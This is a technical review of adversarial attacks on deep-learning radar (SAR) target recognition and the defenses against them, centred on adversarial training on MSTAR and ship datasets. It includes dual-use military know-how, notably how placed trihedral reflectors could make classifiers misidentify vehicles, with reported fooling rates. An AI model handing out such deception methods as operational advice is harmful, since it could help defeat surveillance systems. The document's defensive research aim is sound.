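# Defenses of Deep Radar Target Recognition Against Adversarial Perturbation

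## Radar images, target classifiers and adversarial perturbations

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), carried by aircraft and satellites, combines echoes gathered along a flight path into a high-resolution image of the ground. It supplies its own illumination, so it works at night, and it can also see through cloud and smoke. The images are hard for people to read, so users with many of them use automatic target recognition (ATR), software that names the class of a target in a sensor image. Over the past decade, deep neural networks have largely replaced older statistical methods for this task. As with networks that classify photographs, a small, deliberate change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, can make them name the wrong class. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A defense is any measure that keeps the classifier's answer right despite the change, or at least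 flags the input as suspect. How well a defense can work depends partly on the physics of the image, which limits what an attacker can alter.

### From echoes to an image

*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a study of simulated attacks, describes the imaging chain. The radar flies past the scene and transmits a series of identical chirps, which are pulses whose frequency changes steadily. An object at distance r returns an echo after a delay of 2r/c, where c is the speed of light. The receiver samples every echo and stacks the samples pulse by pulse into a matrix, with one axis for time within a pulse and the other for position along the flight path. A focusing algorithm then compresses the matrix along both axes to form an image. Each pixel is a complex number with an amplitude and a phase, but most classifiers receive only the amplitude.

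The bandwidth of the chirp determines the radar's resolution in range (along its line of sight), and the span of angles over which it views the scene determines its resolution across that line. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives a bandwidth of 0.59 GHz and an angular span of 0.051 radians, about 3°, for MSTAR, the public data set used in most of this work. The resulting resolution is roughly 25 cm in range and 31 cm across.

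All of this processing is coherent, meaning that echoes add with their phases. At MSTAR's center frequency of 9.6 GHz, the wavelength is 3.1 cm, and moving a reflecting point half a wavelength along the line of sight shifts the phase of its echo by a full cycle. A patch of grass 30 cm wide holds many small reflecting points at random depths. Echoes from such points may reinforce each other in one image cell and nearly cancel in the next. The resulting grainy pattern, called speckle, appears in every SAR image.

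Fracastoro, Magli and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Methods For Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Despeckling*, give the standard model for the intensity y (the squared amplitude) of such a cell:

y = x · n, with p(n) = exp(−n) for n ≥ 0

Here x is the average intensity that the surface's reflectivity would produce, and n is a random factor with a mean and standard deviation of 1, so on a uniform surface the noise is as large as the signal. Under this distribution, almost one pixel in ten falls below a tenth of the mean intensity, and one in twenty exceeds three times the mean. Averaging M independent looks at the same scene reduces the variance of n to 1/M, but the easy ways of obtaining those looks reduce resolution in the same proportion.

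A vehicle does not follow this model. Where smooth metal surfaces meet at right angles, they send the beam straight back to the radar, and that one echo dominates the cell. Fracastoro and colleagues treat such returns as the opposite extreme to speckle, very intense and free of noise. Most other flat panels reflect the beam away from the radar, so they appear dark. The image therefore shows a few bright scattering centers, which are points or short segments from which strong echoes seem to come. The vehicle also blocks the beam from reaching the ground behind it, creating a radar shadow that returns almost nothing. The shadow's outline carries some information about the vehicle's shape.

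### The scattering center model

Several of the attacks and defenses in this field describe a target by its scattering centers and not by its pixels. They use the attributed scattering center model (ASCM), which gives the echo of one center as a function of radar frequency f and aspect angle φ, the direction from which the radar views the target. In the form that Peng and colleagues use, it reads:

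E(f, φ) = A · (j f/f₀)^α · exp(−j (4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)) · sinc((2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ₀)) · exp(−2πf γ sin φ)

Here j is the imaginary unit, f₀ is the center frequency and sinc(u) is sin(u)/u, while x and y now denote position. The echo of a whole target is the sum of one such term per scattering center. Seven parameters describe each scattering center, and two common structures illustrate their roles, the trihedral (three plates that meet at right angles, like the corner of a box) and the dihedral (two plates that meet along an edge).

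| Parameter | Meaning | Trihedral | Dihedral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Amplitude, the strength of the echo | any | any |
| x, y | Position in range and across range | any | any |
| α | How the echo changes with frequency | 1 | 1 |
| L | Length | 0 | above 0 |
| φ₀ | Orientation | 0 (not used) | the angle it faces |
| γ | How a point-like echo changes with aspect | above 0 | 0 |

The exponent α takes one of five values from −1 to 1, depending on the geometry. It is 1 for both of these corners, 0.5 for a cylinder and 0 for a sphere. The two corners differ in their length L. A trihedral has L = 0, so its sinc factor equals 1 at every angle and it appears as a bright point from a wide range of directions. Lemeire and colleagues put the width of its strong response at 90° in azimuth. A dihedral spreads over several pixels, and the sinc factor makes it sharply directional. For a dihedral one meter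 long at 9.6 GHz, the factor falls to zero only 0.9° from the direction it faces. This is one reason the same tank gives noticeably different images after a turn of a few degrees. It also explains why attackers in the literature favor trihedrals, which are cheap, need no power and do not require precise aim.

Focusing is a linear operation, so in the complex image the response of an added reflector adds to the response of the original scene. Simulated attacks rely on this to paste a computed reflector into a recorded image. Peng and colleagues cite linearity but add amplitudes, which is not exact where two echoes overlap, because the echoes may partly cancel.

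### MSTAR and A-ConvNet

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory released the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset in the 1990s. A radar from Sandia National Laboratory recorded the vehicles in X band (around 10 GHz) at a resolution of one foot, from all sides in steps of about one degree. The ten classes are two tanks (T-62 and T-72), four armored carriers and scout vehicles (BMP-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 and BRDM-2), a self-propelled gun (2S1), an anti-aircraft vehicle (ZSU-23-4), a truck (ZIL-131) and a bulldozer (D7).

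One common split, which Peng and colleagues use, has 2,747 training images and 2,425 test images. The radar pointed 17° below the horizontal for the training set and 15° below for the test set. Each image is 128×128 pixels. The usual practice, which A-ConvNet's designers introduced, is to train on random 88×88 crops and test on the central crop, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. Some papers use a larger version of this split, with 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images, so accuracies from different papers do not always refer to the same test set.

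A-ConvNet is the small network that serves as the standard test model. *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2016) introduced it because ordinary convolutional networks overfitted badly on so few images. It uses convolutional layers, which slide small filters across their input and reuse the same weights everywhere. It omits fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every pair of input and output and usually hold most of a network's parameters. The version that Peng and colleagues rebuilt has 303,498 parameters, compared with 58 million for AlexNet, a well-known network for photographs that they trained on the same data.

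Chen and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 99% on the ten classes. The rebuilt version reached 98.1%, or about 46 errors in 2,425 images, and Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured 99.1% with a much larger modern network. Clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) therefore normally starts at 98 to 99%, and a defense that lowers it by several points has a noticeable drawback. The test is easy, though, because each class in the common split is a single vehicle, shown in the training and test images at almost the same angle. Shaya's network still scored 73.3% after the vehicle was removed from the image.

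### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Let F be a classifier, x an image and y its true class. An adversarial example is an image x + δ for which

F(x + δ) ≠ y, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the attack may make, measured by the norm ‖·‖ₚ. Peng and colleagues list three usual choices of norm. The L∞ norm (or max norm) is the largest change to any single pixel, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. A budget of 4/255 in the L∞ norm thus lets every pixel change by up to 4 steps on the 255-step scale of an 8-bit image. This limit is the same everywhere, in the radar shadow as well as on the vehicle, whereas speckle scales with the local signal and is weak where the image is dark.

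To find δ, most attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss L(x, y) is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and its gradient with respect to the image tells for every pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

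x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

This takes one gradient computation. For a two-class classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, it finds the most damaging change that the budget allows; for a deep network it is an approximation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

The projection Π returns the image to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. For the L∞ norm, it clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images of handwritten digits and small photographs. The runs ended at many different perturbed images with nearly the same loss. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack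 relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD became the usual attack for testing defenses. The conjecture applies only if the attacker can obtain useful gradients, and some defenses prevent this without removing the classifier's errors on perturbed images.

Why such small changes should matter is easiest to see in a linear classifier, the case from which Goodfellow and colleagues start. Suppose that the score for "tank" is a weighted sum of the pixels of an 88×88 crop, so that there are 7,744 weights, and suppose that their mean absolute value is 0.01. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 per pixel brightens each pixel that has a positive weight and darkens each pixel that has a negative one. One pixel contributes on average 0.01 × 4/255, or about 0.00016, which is negligible. All of them push the same way, however, and the total shift is

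7,744 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 1.2

That shift is enough to take an image from 77% confidence in the right class to even odds in a two-class logistic classifier. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 4/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.014, smaller by a factor of 88 (the square root of 7,744). A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still fail under a perturbation too small to notice in any single pixel. With the same limit per pixel, the shift from an adversarial perturbation also grows with the number of pixels. On the full 128×128 image, with the same mean weight, it would be about 2.6. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough over short distances to be vulnerable in the same way, and the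 success of their one-step method on several kinds of network supports this argument.

Papers report the outcome of an attack in two ways. The fooling rate is the share of images on which the attack causes a wrong classification. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the classifier still gets right. The two do not always add up to 100%, because many papers compute the fooling rate only on images that the classifier got right before the attack.

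### Pixels and reflectors

The attacker in the preceding formulas edits numbers in an image file, which is realistic enough for a photograph on a website. A SAR image, however, is formed inside the radar's own processing system. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* that an adversary would have to break into that system to alter pixels at will. An insider or an intruder in the processing chain might manage this, but the crew of a vehicle on the ground could not.

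The second threat is that the crew could place reflectors on or near the vehicle. Peng and colleagues define an adversarial scatterer as an added response that obeys the ASCM. The attack searches over the model's seven parameters instead of thousands of pixels. Its budget limits the number of scatterers and caps the strength of each at that of the brightest part of the target. The resulting change is large at a few pixels, with faint side lobes around them, and close to zero elsewhere. It can easily exceed an L∞ budget of 4/255 by an order of magnitude, so resistance to small changes in every pixel does not imply resistance to one bright point.

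This threat is serious in simulation. Peng and colleagues attacked eight networks with 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight had classified correctly. The average fooling rate was 53.7% with one scatterer and 87.2% with three. Those attacks could place scatterers in the radar shadow, where a real reflector would receive hardly any signal to return. Ye and colleagues therefore placed scatterers only on the vehicle, where they would also move with it. Lemeire and colleagues did not assume that the attacker knows the radar's viewing direction in advance, and their four trihedrals still reached a fooling rate of 69.1% against A-ConvNet.

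Lemeire and colleagues state that no one has physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR recognition system, and that the whole field evaluates its "physical" attacks by simulation. Ruan, Cui and Mao (2024), in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, use "pseudo-physical" for attacks that apply scattering models to finished images without going through the actual imaging process. So far, defenses that withstand adversarial scatterers have done so only in simulation.

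### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and can compute exact gradients. FGSM and PGD in their plain form are white-box attacks. Few real opponents would have that knowledge, but the white-box test is still the more informative one for a defender because its results still apply if the classifier's details leak.

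An attacker without the weights can train a substitute network on similar data, attack the substitute and hope that the same image fools the real classifier. This transfer attack works because networks trained for the same task tend to make related errors. It is weaker than a white-box attack but still a threat. Peng and colleagues computed scatterers for one network, VGG11, using three per image, and these fooled the other seven networks 33.0% of the time on average.

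A black-box attack is one made without access to the classifier's internals. Many authors include transfer attacks, but others reserve the term for query attacks, in which the attacker submits many inputs and uses the classifier's outputs to infer which changes help. Query attacks make sense for someone with access to the processing chain. A vehicle crew would rarely learn how the radar's software had classified their vehicle, so transfer is the more plausible method for attacks that use reflectors.

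None of these categories refers to the defense. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defense. Many published tests are white-box with respect to the classifier but do not account for a filter or detector placed in front of it.

### Where a defense can act

*Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine defenses and groups them by whether they act on the input, the model or the output. Eight of the nine were tested on MSTAR. Only one was tested against adversarial scatterers, and the others were tested only against pixel perturbations. The defenses that act on the model either change the training data or change the features the classifier relies on, and it helps to treat these two rather different approaches separately.

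In adversarial training, the defender generates adversarial examples as the network trains, adds them to the training data, and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The examples may contain pixel perturbations or simulated scatterers. The network keeps its structure and runs as fast as before, but training takes much longer. Gao and colleagues find the benefit clearest when the attack is of a known type.

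An input defense processes each image before classification to remove the adversarial perturbation. In radar, speckle filters are the obvious candidates, and learned generative models are a newer option. This preprocessing can be added before any existing classifier, but it also alters unattacked images, which reduces accuracy on them somewhat.

Changing the features means building the classifier around quantities that should be hard for an attacker to manipulate, such as the positions and types of the scattering centers. Gao and colleagues say such designs are easier to interpret but fit poorly with mainstream network architectures. These features offer less protection against reflectors than against pixel noise, because a trihedral on the hull is itself a real scattering center.

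A detector at the output examines the classifier's response to an image and flags the image if it looks manipulated. The classifier does not need to change. But the detector cannot identify the vehicle, so someone still has to do that after an alarm.

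## Adversarial training against pixel perturbations

Most adversarial training of SAR classifiers follows Mądry and colleagues' 2017 formulation, using PGD as the attack during training and usually as the main test afterwards.

### The min-max objective

The defender looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

E is the average over the training images x and their true classes y. The inner maximum is the highest loss that a perturbation within the budget ε can cause on an image, and the outer minimization selects weights that keep this loss low. With ε = 0, the formula describes ordinary training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates it.

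*ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a method for fitting robust classifiers onto small hardware, uses a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten PGD steps of 2/255 each. With those settings, one training step goes as follows.

1. The program takes a small batch of training images and holds the weights fixed. For each image it runs the ten PGD steps. Four moves in one direction use up the budget, so the later ones mostly correct pixels whose best direction has changed along the way.
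2. It classifies the altered images and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true class. If the attack has pushed the probability for a T-72 from 0.95 down to 0.10, the loss has risen from 0.05 to 2.30.
3. It computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a little way in the direction that lowers it.

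The weights change slightly after each batch, so the attack has to start again for the next one. A fixed set of adversarial examples, computed once on the original network, would not be enough, because the network could learn to classify those correctly and still fail on new ones.

The same point applies to testing. Adversarial training has no separate component for an attacker to get around, so a white-box attack on the trained network already takes the defense into account. An attack on the original, undefended network does not, even if the testers then feed the resulting images to the defended one. That is only a transfer attack, and the papers in this area differ on which of the two they ran. (Even an attack on the right network can fail for the wrong reason, if training has hidden useful gradients and left the errors in place.)

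### Why clean accuracy falls and the cost rises

A two-class linear classifier shows why robustness can cost accuracy on unaltered images. Let the classes be y = +1 and y = −1 and the score be w·x, a weighted sum of the pixels. The worst perturbation shifts each pixel by ε against its weight, which lowers the correct class's margin by ε Σ|wᵢ|. The inner maximum then has an exact form:

log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε Σ|wᵢ|))

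Suppose pixel i averages μᵢ above some midpoint for one class and μᵢ below it for the other. A weight wᵢ on this pixel adds |wᵢ| |μᵢ| to the average margin, and the attacker can subtract ε |wᵢ|. The weight therefore increases the average margin under attack only if |μᵢ| is larger than ε.

Suppose 1,000 faint pixels each have a μ of 2/255 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 20/255. Any one of them is nearly useless, but their sum classifies 99.9% of clean images correctly. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can push every average to the wrong side, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore these pixels and rely on the stronger evidence that remains. If that evidence separates the classes less well, clean accuracy falls. In a radar image, much of the faint evidence probably lies in the background and the shadow.

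Adversarial training works less well when training data is scarce. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition*, point out that learning robust features takes many more examples than learning ordinary ones, and that from about the middle of training, the gap between robustness on the training images and robustness on test images keeps growing. MSTAR has fewer than 3,000 training images in the common split. When Xu and colleagues applied supervised PGD training to ResNet18, a standard network for photographs, its clean accuracy fell from 97.7% to 86.2%. With only a tenth of the labels, clean accuracy was 77.2% after ordinary training and 42.8% after adversarial training.

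The size of the drop in accuracy seems to depend heavily on the perturbation budget. In *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained with a budget of 1/255 and lost less than one point on every network they tried. Two of the networks even improved on ship images. The researchers suggest that the adversarial examples acted as extra training data and reduced overfitting.

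Computing time is easier to predict. Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about the same as an ordinary training update, so training with ten steps takes about eleven times as much computation. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), which trained classifiers entirely on simulated radar images, replaced a 50-step PGD with FGSM, which takes only one step and also gave better results. However, its aim was to make the classifiers work on measured images, not to withstand a determined attacker. Chen, Zhang and colleagues saved time by starting from a network that ordinary training had already made accurate.

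Adversarial training does not slow the finished network if its size stays the same, but Wickramasinghe and colleagues note that the method often needs a wider or deeper network to reach a good compromise between clean and robust accuracy.

### Five architectures at a budget of 1/255

The study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues is the most useful for comparing architectures. They used A-ConvNet, two VGG networks and two ResNets. VGG networks stack small filters and end in fully connected layers. ResNets add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, which makes very deep networks trainable. They first trained each network normally for 100 epochs (full passes over the training data), then fine-tuned it on ten-step PGD examples with an L∞ budget of 1/255.

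They then ran six white-box attacks on the original networks and again on the fine-tuned ones, so the results after training come from attacks on the defended model. Three of the attacks were FGSM, a 50-step PGD, and BIM, which is PGD without the random starting point. The other three, DeepFool, C&W and FMN, search for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. Where that change exceeded the budget, they scaled it back, which may have undone some successful attacks. The table gives accuracy on MSTAR in percent, before and after adversarial training.

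| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | PGD, L∞ budget 1/255 | PGD, L2 budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.39 | 98.9 → 98.2 | 26.3 → 84.1 | 6.8 → 51.4 |
| VGG11 | 18.7 | 98.3 → 97.9 | 7.3 → 82.4 | 4.0 → 56.8 |
| VGG16 | 24.2 | 99.0 → 99.0 | 8.6 → 79.4 | 4.0 → 51.2 |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 | 99.1 → 99.1 | 6.8 → 85.9 | 1.2 → 61.6 |
| ResNet101 | 42.5 | 97.1 → 96.9 | 27.7 → 71.3 | 19.1 → 51.9 |

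Undefended networks that score 97 to 99% on clean images fall below 30% when an attack can change every pixel by one gray level. Adversarial training recovers most of the lost accuracy and barely lowers accuracy on clean images. The other L∞ attacks gave similar figures, and the adversarially trained networks scored between 71% and 90% across all five.

The L2 results are clearly worse, even though the L2 attack is limited to a smaller Euclidean length. Changing every value in these two-channel, 96×96-pixel images by 1/255 produces a perturbation of length 0.53, while the L2 attack is limited to 0.3. However, the L2 attack can concentrate its changes on the pixels that matter most. Training against changes spread evenly over the image helps less against concentrated changes, so it may also help less against reflectors.

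Adversarial training also offers little protection against perturbations even slightly larger than those used in training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues raised the strength of PGD and found that the adversarially trained networks had lost nearly all resistance at a perturbation size of 3/255. A-ConvNet declined more slowly than the ResNets.

A repeat of the experiment used OpenSARShip, a set of ship images from the Sentinel-1 satellites with much coarser resolution than MSTAR. The networks classified three types of ship (bulk carriers, container ships and tankers) with about 80% accuracy before any attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 52.9% to 77.7% for A-ConvNet and from 11.2% to 75.3% for ResNet101, while both VGG networks ended at 70.2%. FMN was the stronger attack here, reducing the accuracy of the trained VGG16 to 61.8% and the trained A-ConvNet to 71.6%.

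A general rule about architecture is hard to draw from these results. A-ConvNet has about one hundredth of ResNet101's parameters but is much more robust on MSTAR after adversarial training. Under PGD on that dataset, ResNet101 was the most robust network before adversarial training and the least robust afterwards. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suspect that their training procedure caused this reversal, because the starting point limits what fine-tuning can achieve, and ResNet101 started with the lowest clean accuracy. They recommend dropping fully connected layers and using large filters. The ship results support this, but under the L2 attack on MSTAR, the adversarially trained VGG11, which has fully connected layers, did better than A-ConvNet.

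FMN also gives a rough measure of how far each image lies from the nearest class boundary. Training generally increased this distance, though unevenly, and decreased it for some images. Average robust accuracy can therefore hide images that have become easier to attack.

### What changes inside the network

Chen, Zhang and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to see which pixels the networks relied on. The method starts from a class's score and works backward through the network. At each layer, it divides each neuron's share of the score among that neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a share. In the resulting map, positive shares mark evidence for the class and negative shares mark evidence against it.

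For several bulk carriers that both versions of VGG16 classified correctly, the ordinary network's maps put much of the weight on the water around the ship, and the adversarially trained network's maps concentrated on the ship itself. In one image, the ordinary network's answer depended mainly on echoes from the two ends of the hull, which counted against the class, while the trained network's depended on echoes from the center and right, which counted in favor. When container ship images were put under a PGD attack, an ordinary ResNet101's map shifted to irrelevant background and the network misclassified the ships. The trained network's map barely changed.

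In both MSTAR examples, a 2S1 and a BTR-60, the ordinary networks relied partly on the background and the shadow, while the adversarially trained ones relied on strong echoes from the vehicle. This agrees with Shaya's finding that a network could classify most MSTAR images with the vehicle removed. Xu and colleagues had also found, using two other visualization methods on MSTAR, that the active region was smaller and closer to the target in defended networks. This pattern also fits the linear example above, in which adversarial training discards many weak cues and keeps the strong ones.

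This evidence calls for caution because the maps come from a few chosen images, and some misclassified images had maps that looked ordinary. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also interpret the change in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They write in their results that training teaches the network to use strong scattering better, but in discussing land-cover images they write that it shifts attention from single bright points to the overall arrangement. Both kinds of network also still used only a few of the target's scattering centers, whereas a radar engineer would want to use the full pattern.

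Closer attention to bright echoes also does not protect a network against false ones. Peng and colleagues found that a PGD-trained A-ConvNet did not withstand adversarial scatterers.

### Training at 8/255, then shrinking the network

Radar satellites and drones have little power and memory, so a robust classifier that only runs on a server is of limited use to them. Wickramasinghe and colleagues studied how much of an adversarially trained network they could remove before its robustness suffered. Their three convolutional networks were AlexNet, the SAR design Two-Stream, and Attn-CNN, a small network whose attention mechanism weights some features above others. They used MSTAR and five classes of FUSAR-Ship, a set of ship images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3. They trained all three networks on PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 and tested them against a 20-step PGD attack with the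 same budget.

Compression consists of pruning and quantization. Pruning removes whole channels, each of which is the output of one filter. The program estimates each channel's importance, meaning how much the loss would change without it, by multiplying the channel's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. It also estimates how much time or hardware removing the channel would save. It then repeatedly removes the channel with the highest ratio of saving to importance. After each removal, it measures robust accuracy under a PGD attack, and it stops once that accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its starting value. Ten more epochs of adversarial training recover some of the lost accuracy. Quantization then stores the weights of the convolutional and fully connected layers as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers.

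The table compares each network before and after both steps. The last column gives the time per image on one type of FPGA (a chip whose circuits the user can configure). Both figures in that column are for quantized networks, so the difference comes from pruning alone.

| Network and data | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Size (MB) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN, MSTAR | 97.6 → 97.5 | 75.7 → 73.8 | 1.96 → 0.54 | 1.08 → 0.44 |
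| AlexNet, MSTAR | 92.3 → 92.4 | 75.4 → 73.1 | 228 → 12.5 | 0.98 → 0.22 |
| Two-Stream, MSTAR | 94.8 → 94.1 | 83.8 → 82.5 | 1.01 → 0.18 | 0.43 → 0.29 |
| Attn-CNN, FUSAR-Ship | 54.5 → 52.8 | 42.4 → 40.7 | 1.96 → 0.66 | 1.08 → 0.58 |
| AlexNet, FUSAR-Ship | 45.0 → 44.6 | 39.0 → 39.0 | 228 → 17.9 | 0.98 → 0.20 |
| Two-Stream, FUSAR-Ship | 52.1 → 51.4 | 41.8 → 41.3 | 1.01 → 0.24 | 0.43 → 0.27 |

Compression made AlexNet for MSTAR 18 times smaller and lowered its robust accuracy by 2.3 points. In the largest speedup that Wickramasinghe and colleagues report, the compressed AlexNet for ships ran 68 times faster on the FPGA than the full network did on a server processor. Compression alone made that network about eight times faster on the server processor, and moving it to the FPGA made it about eight times faster again. Pruning made AlexNet between four and five times faster on the FPGA, but made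 almost no difference on a graphics processor once the network was quantized.

They also tried a smaller FPGA, with resources comparable to those of chips built for space. On it, Attn-CNN took 17.4 ms per MSTAR image before pruning and 3.3 ms in its fastest version, which had a robust accuracy of 70.8%.

For the 32-bit networks, these are white-box attacks on the defended model. The 8-bit figures may be too high. Rounding to integers has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD needs a workaround to run on a quantized network, and a poor workaround would make the network look more robust than it is. The pruned 32-bit networks avoid this problem. Their robust accuracies on MSTAR were 74.1% (Attn-CNN), 73.9% (AlexNet) and 83.3% (Two-Stream), so most of the robustness survived pruning.

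Training at 8/255 evidently gives much more robustness than training at 1/255. These networks hold 75 to 84% on MSTAR at a perturbation budget well above the one at which the networks of Chen, Zhang and colleagues failed almost completely, though the architectures differ, so the comparison is loose. The three networks also show a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, as Two-Stream is the most robust on MSTAR but its clean accuracy is almost three points lower than Attn-CNN's. All three do poorly on FUSAR-Ship, even without an attack. That task has only 500 training images and very uneven classes, which makes it a very unfavorable setting for adversarial training, since the method needs a lot of data.

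### Adversarial training without labels

Labeled radar images are scarce because someone has to know what vehicle or ship each one shows. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for a form of adversarial training that could learn from unlabeled images. Their method, unsupervised adversarial contrastive learning (UACL), builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two versions of the same image.

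The pairs come from a single image x. One member is a randomly altered copy t(x), which the program crops, flips, blurs or changes in tone. The other is x itself, with an adversarial perturbation. The altered copy goes through a target network f and the perturbed image x′ through an online network q. Each network produces a list of numbers that represents the image, and the program measures the distance between the two after scaling both to length 1:

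D = ‖ f(t(x)) / ‖f(t(x))‖ − q(x′) / ‖q(x′)‖ ‖² = 2 − 2 cos φ

where φ is now the angle between the two representations. In ordinary PGD, the attack raises the loss for the true class. Here there is no class, so the attack raises D. It looks for the small change to x that moves its representation as far as possible from that of the altered copy. The training step then updates the online network to make D small again. The target network follows slowly, keeping 99% of its old weights at each update and taking 1% from the online network. This is again a min-max problem, with the other view of the image in the place of the label.

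The resulting network represents images but cannot yet classify them. A final stage of ordinary training on labeled clean images turns it into a classifier, so only the robust training does without labels.

Many contrastive methods also use negative pairs, pairs of different images whose representations the training pushes apart. UACL doesn't use them, which saves time. Its pretraining on MSTAR took about 17.5 hours, compared with 25 and 29 hours for two earlier adversarial methods that use negative pairs.

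The MSTAR results all use ResNet18 and L∞ perturbation budgets. BYOL is a contrastive method that uses no adversarial examples. TRADES is a supervised defense that penalizes differences between the network's outputs for an image and its perturbed version.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD at 8/255 (%) | PGD at 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| BYOL | 99.5 | 29.2 | 5.0 |
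| Supervised PGD training | 86.2 | 79.1 | 70.0 |
| TRADES | 90.9 | 80.9 | 66.0 |
| UACL | 95.1 | 80.9 | 60.7 |
| UACL, then fast supervised adversarial training | 97.0 | 95.4 | 92.2 |

Compared with supervised PGD training, UACL is nine points more accurate on clean images and about two points more accurate under perturbations of 8/255, but nine points less accurate at 16/255. Its advantage is largest when labels are few. With a tenth of the labels, UACL reached 64.5% on clean images and 62.4% at 8/255, while supervised PGD training reached about 43% on both.

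To compare the defenses uniformly, Xu and colleagues computed every adversarial example on the ordinary classifier, not on the defended networks, and showed the same images to each defense. The robust accuracies therefore measure only resistance to transfer attacks.

BYOL's results show how much this matters. BYOL includes no defense, yet its accuracy at 8/255 is 29%, compared with 2% for the ordinary network. Under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5, the figures are 93% and 18%. This is probably because the perturbations fit the ordinary network's weights and work less well on other networks. UACL's 81% is far above BYOL's 29%, so UACL probably does add robustness of its own, but it is unknown how much of the 81% would remain under a white-box attack. The same is true of the 95.4% in the last row, which would be extraordinary if the attack had targeted the defended network.

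Their results on FUSAR-Ship add little. The test set has 86 images, so each image accounts for more than one percentage point of accuracy, and supervised PGD training scored 60.5% both with and without an attack.

*FACTUAL* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) brings class labels back into pretraining. It matches each image with every other image of its class, clean or perturbed, whereas UACL matches an image only with versions of itself. All T-72 images should therefore end up close together and away from all T-62 images. The training set contains PGD examples at 8/255 and simulated scatterers. With a larger network, ResNet50, the method reached 99.7% on clean MSTAR images and 89.6% under PGD at 8/255.

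The comparison that makes this look like a clear advance on UACL has two problems. Wang and colleagues say they followed the earlier settings exactly. If those settings include the network used to compute the attack, their 89.6% is also a transfer result. They also list plain adversarial training at 60.5% for both clean and robust accuracy on MSTAR, but those are Xu and colleagues' figures for FUSAR-Ship. The MSTAR figures are 86.2% clean and 79.1% robust, so plain adversarial training was a much stronger competitor than it appears in their table.

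### Phase errors, interpretable models and searched architectures

Adversarial training can also help against disturbances that no attacker caused. If a radar's position is not known to a fraction of a wavelength, the echoes combine with the wrong phases, and the image blurs or shows faint copies of bright points. In *Advanced techniques for robust SAR ATR*, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2020) tested adversarially trained networks on images with noise and phase errors of this kind. In some cases, training recovered 40% in accuracy that would otherwise have been lost to the noise. It also helped by up to 10% under extended operating conditions, where the test images are taken in different circumstances from the training images. These gains are not robust accuracies, because nobody chose the disturbances and there is therefore no attack budget. More complex networks gained more, whereas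 ResNet101, the largest network of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, was the least robust on MSTAR after training.

*SAR-AD-BagNet* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combines adversarial defense with a model designed to be interpretable. BagNet-type networks score small patches of an image separately and add up the scores, so a user can see which patches led to the answer. Gao and colleagues list a defense built on the SAR version of BagNet, evidently this one, as tested on MSTAR with FGSM, PGD, C&W and DeepFool. Their table does not show how well the defense held up, because it gives no budgets or accuracies and does not separate attacks on the defended network from transferred ones.

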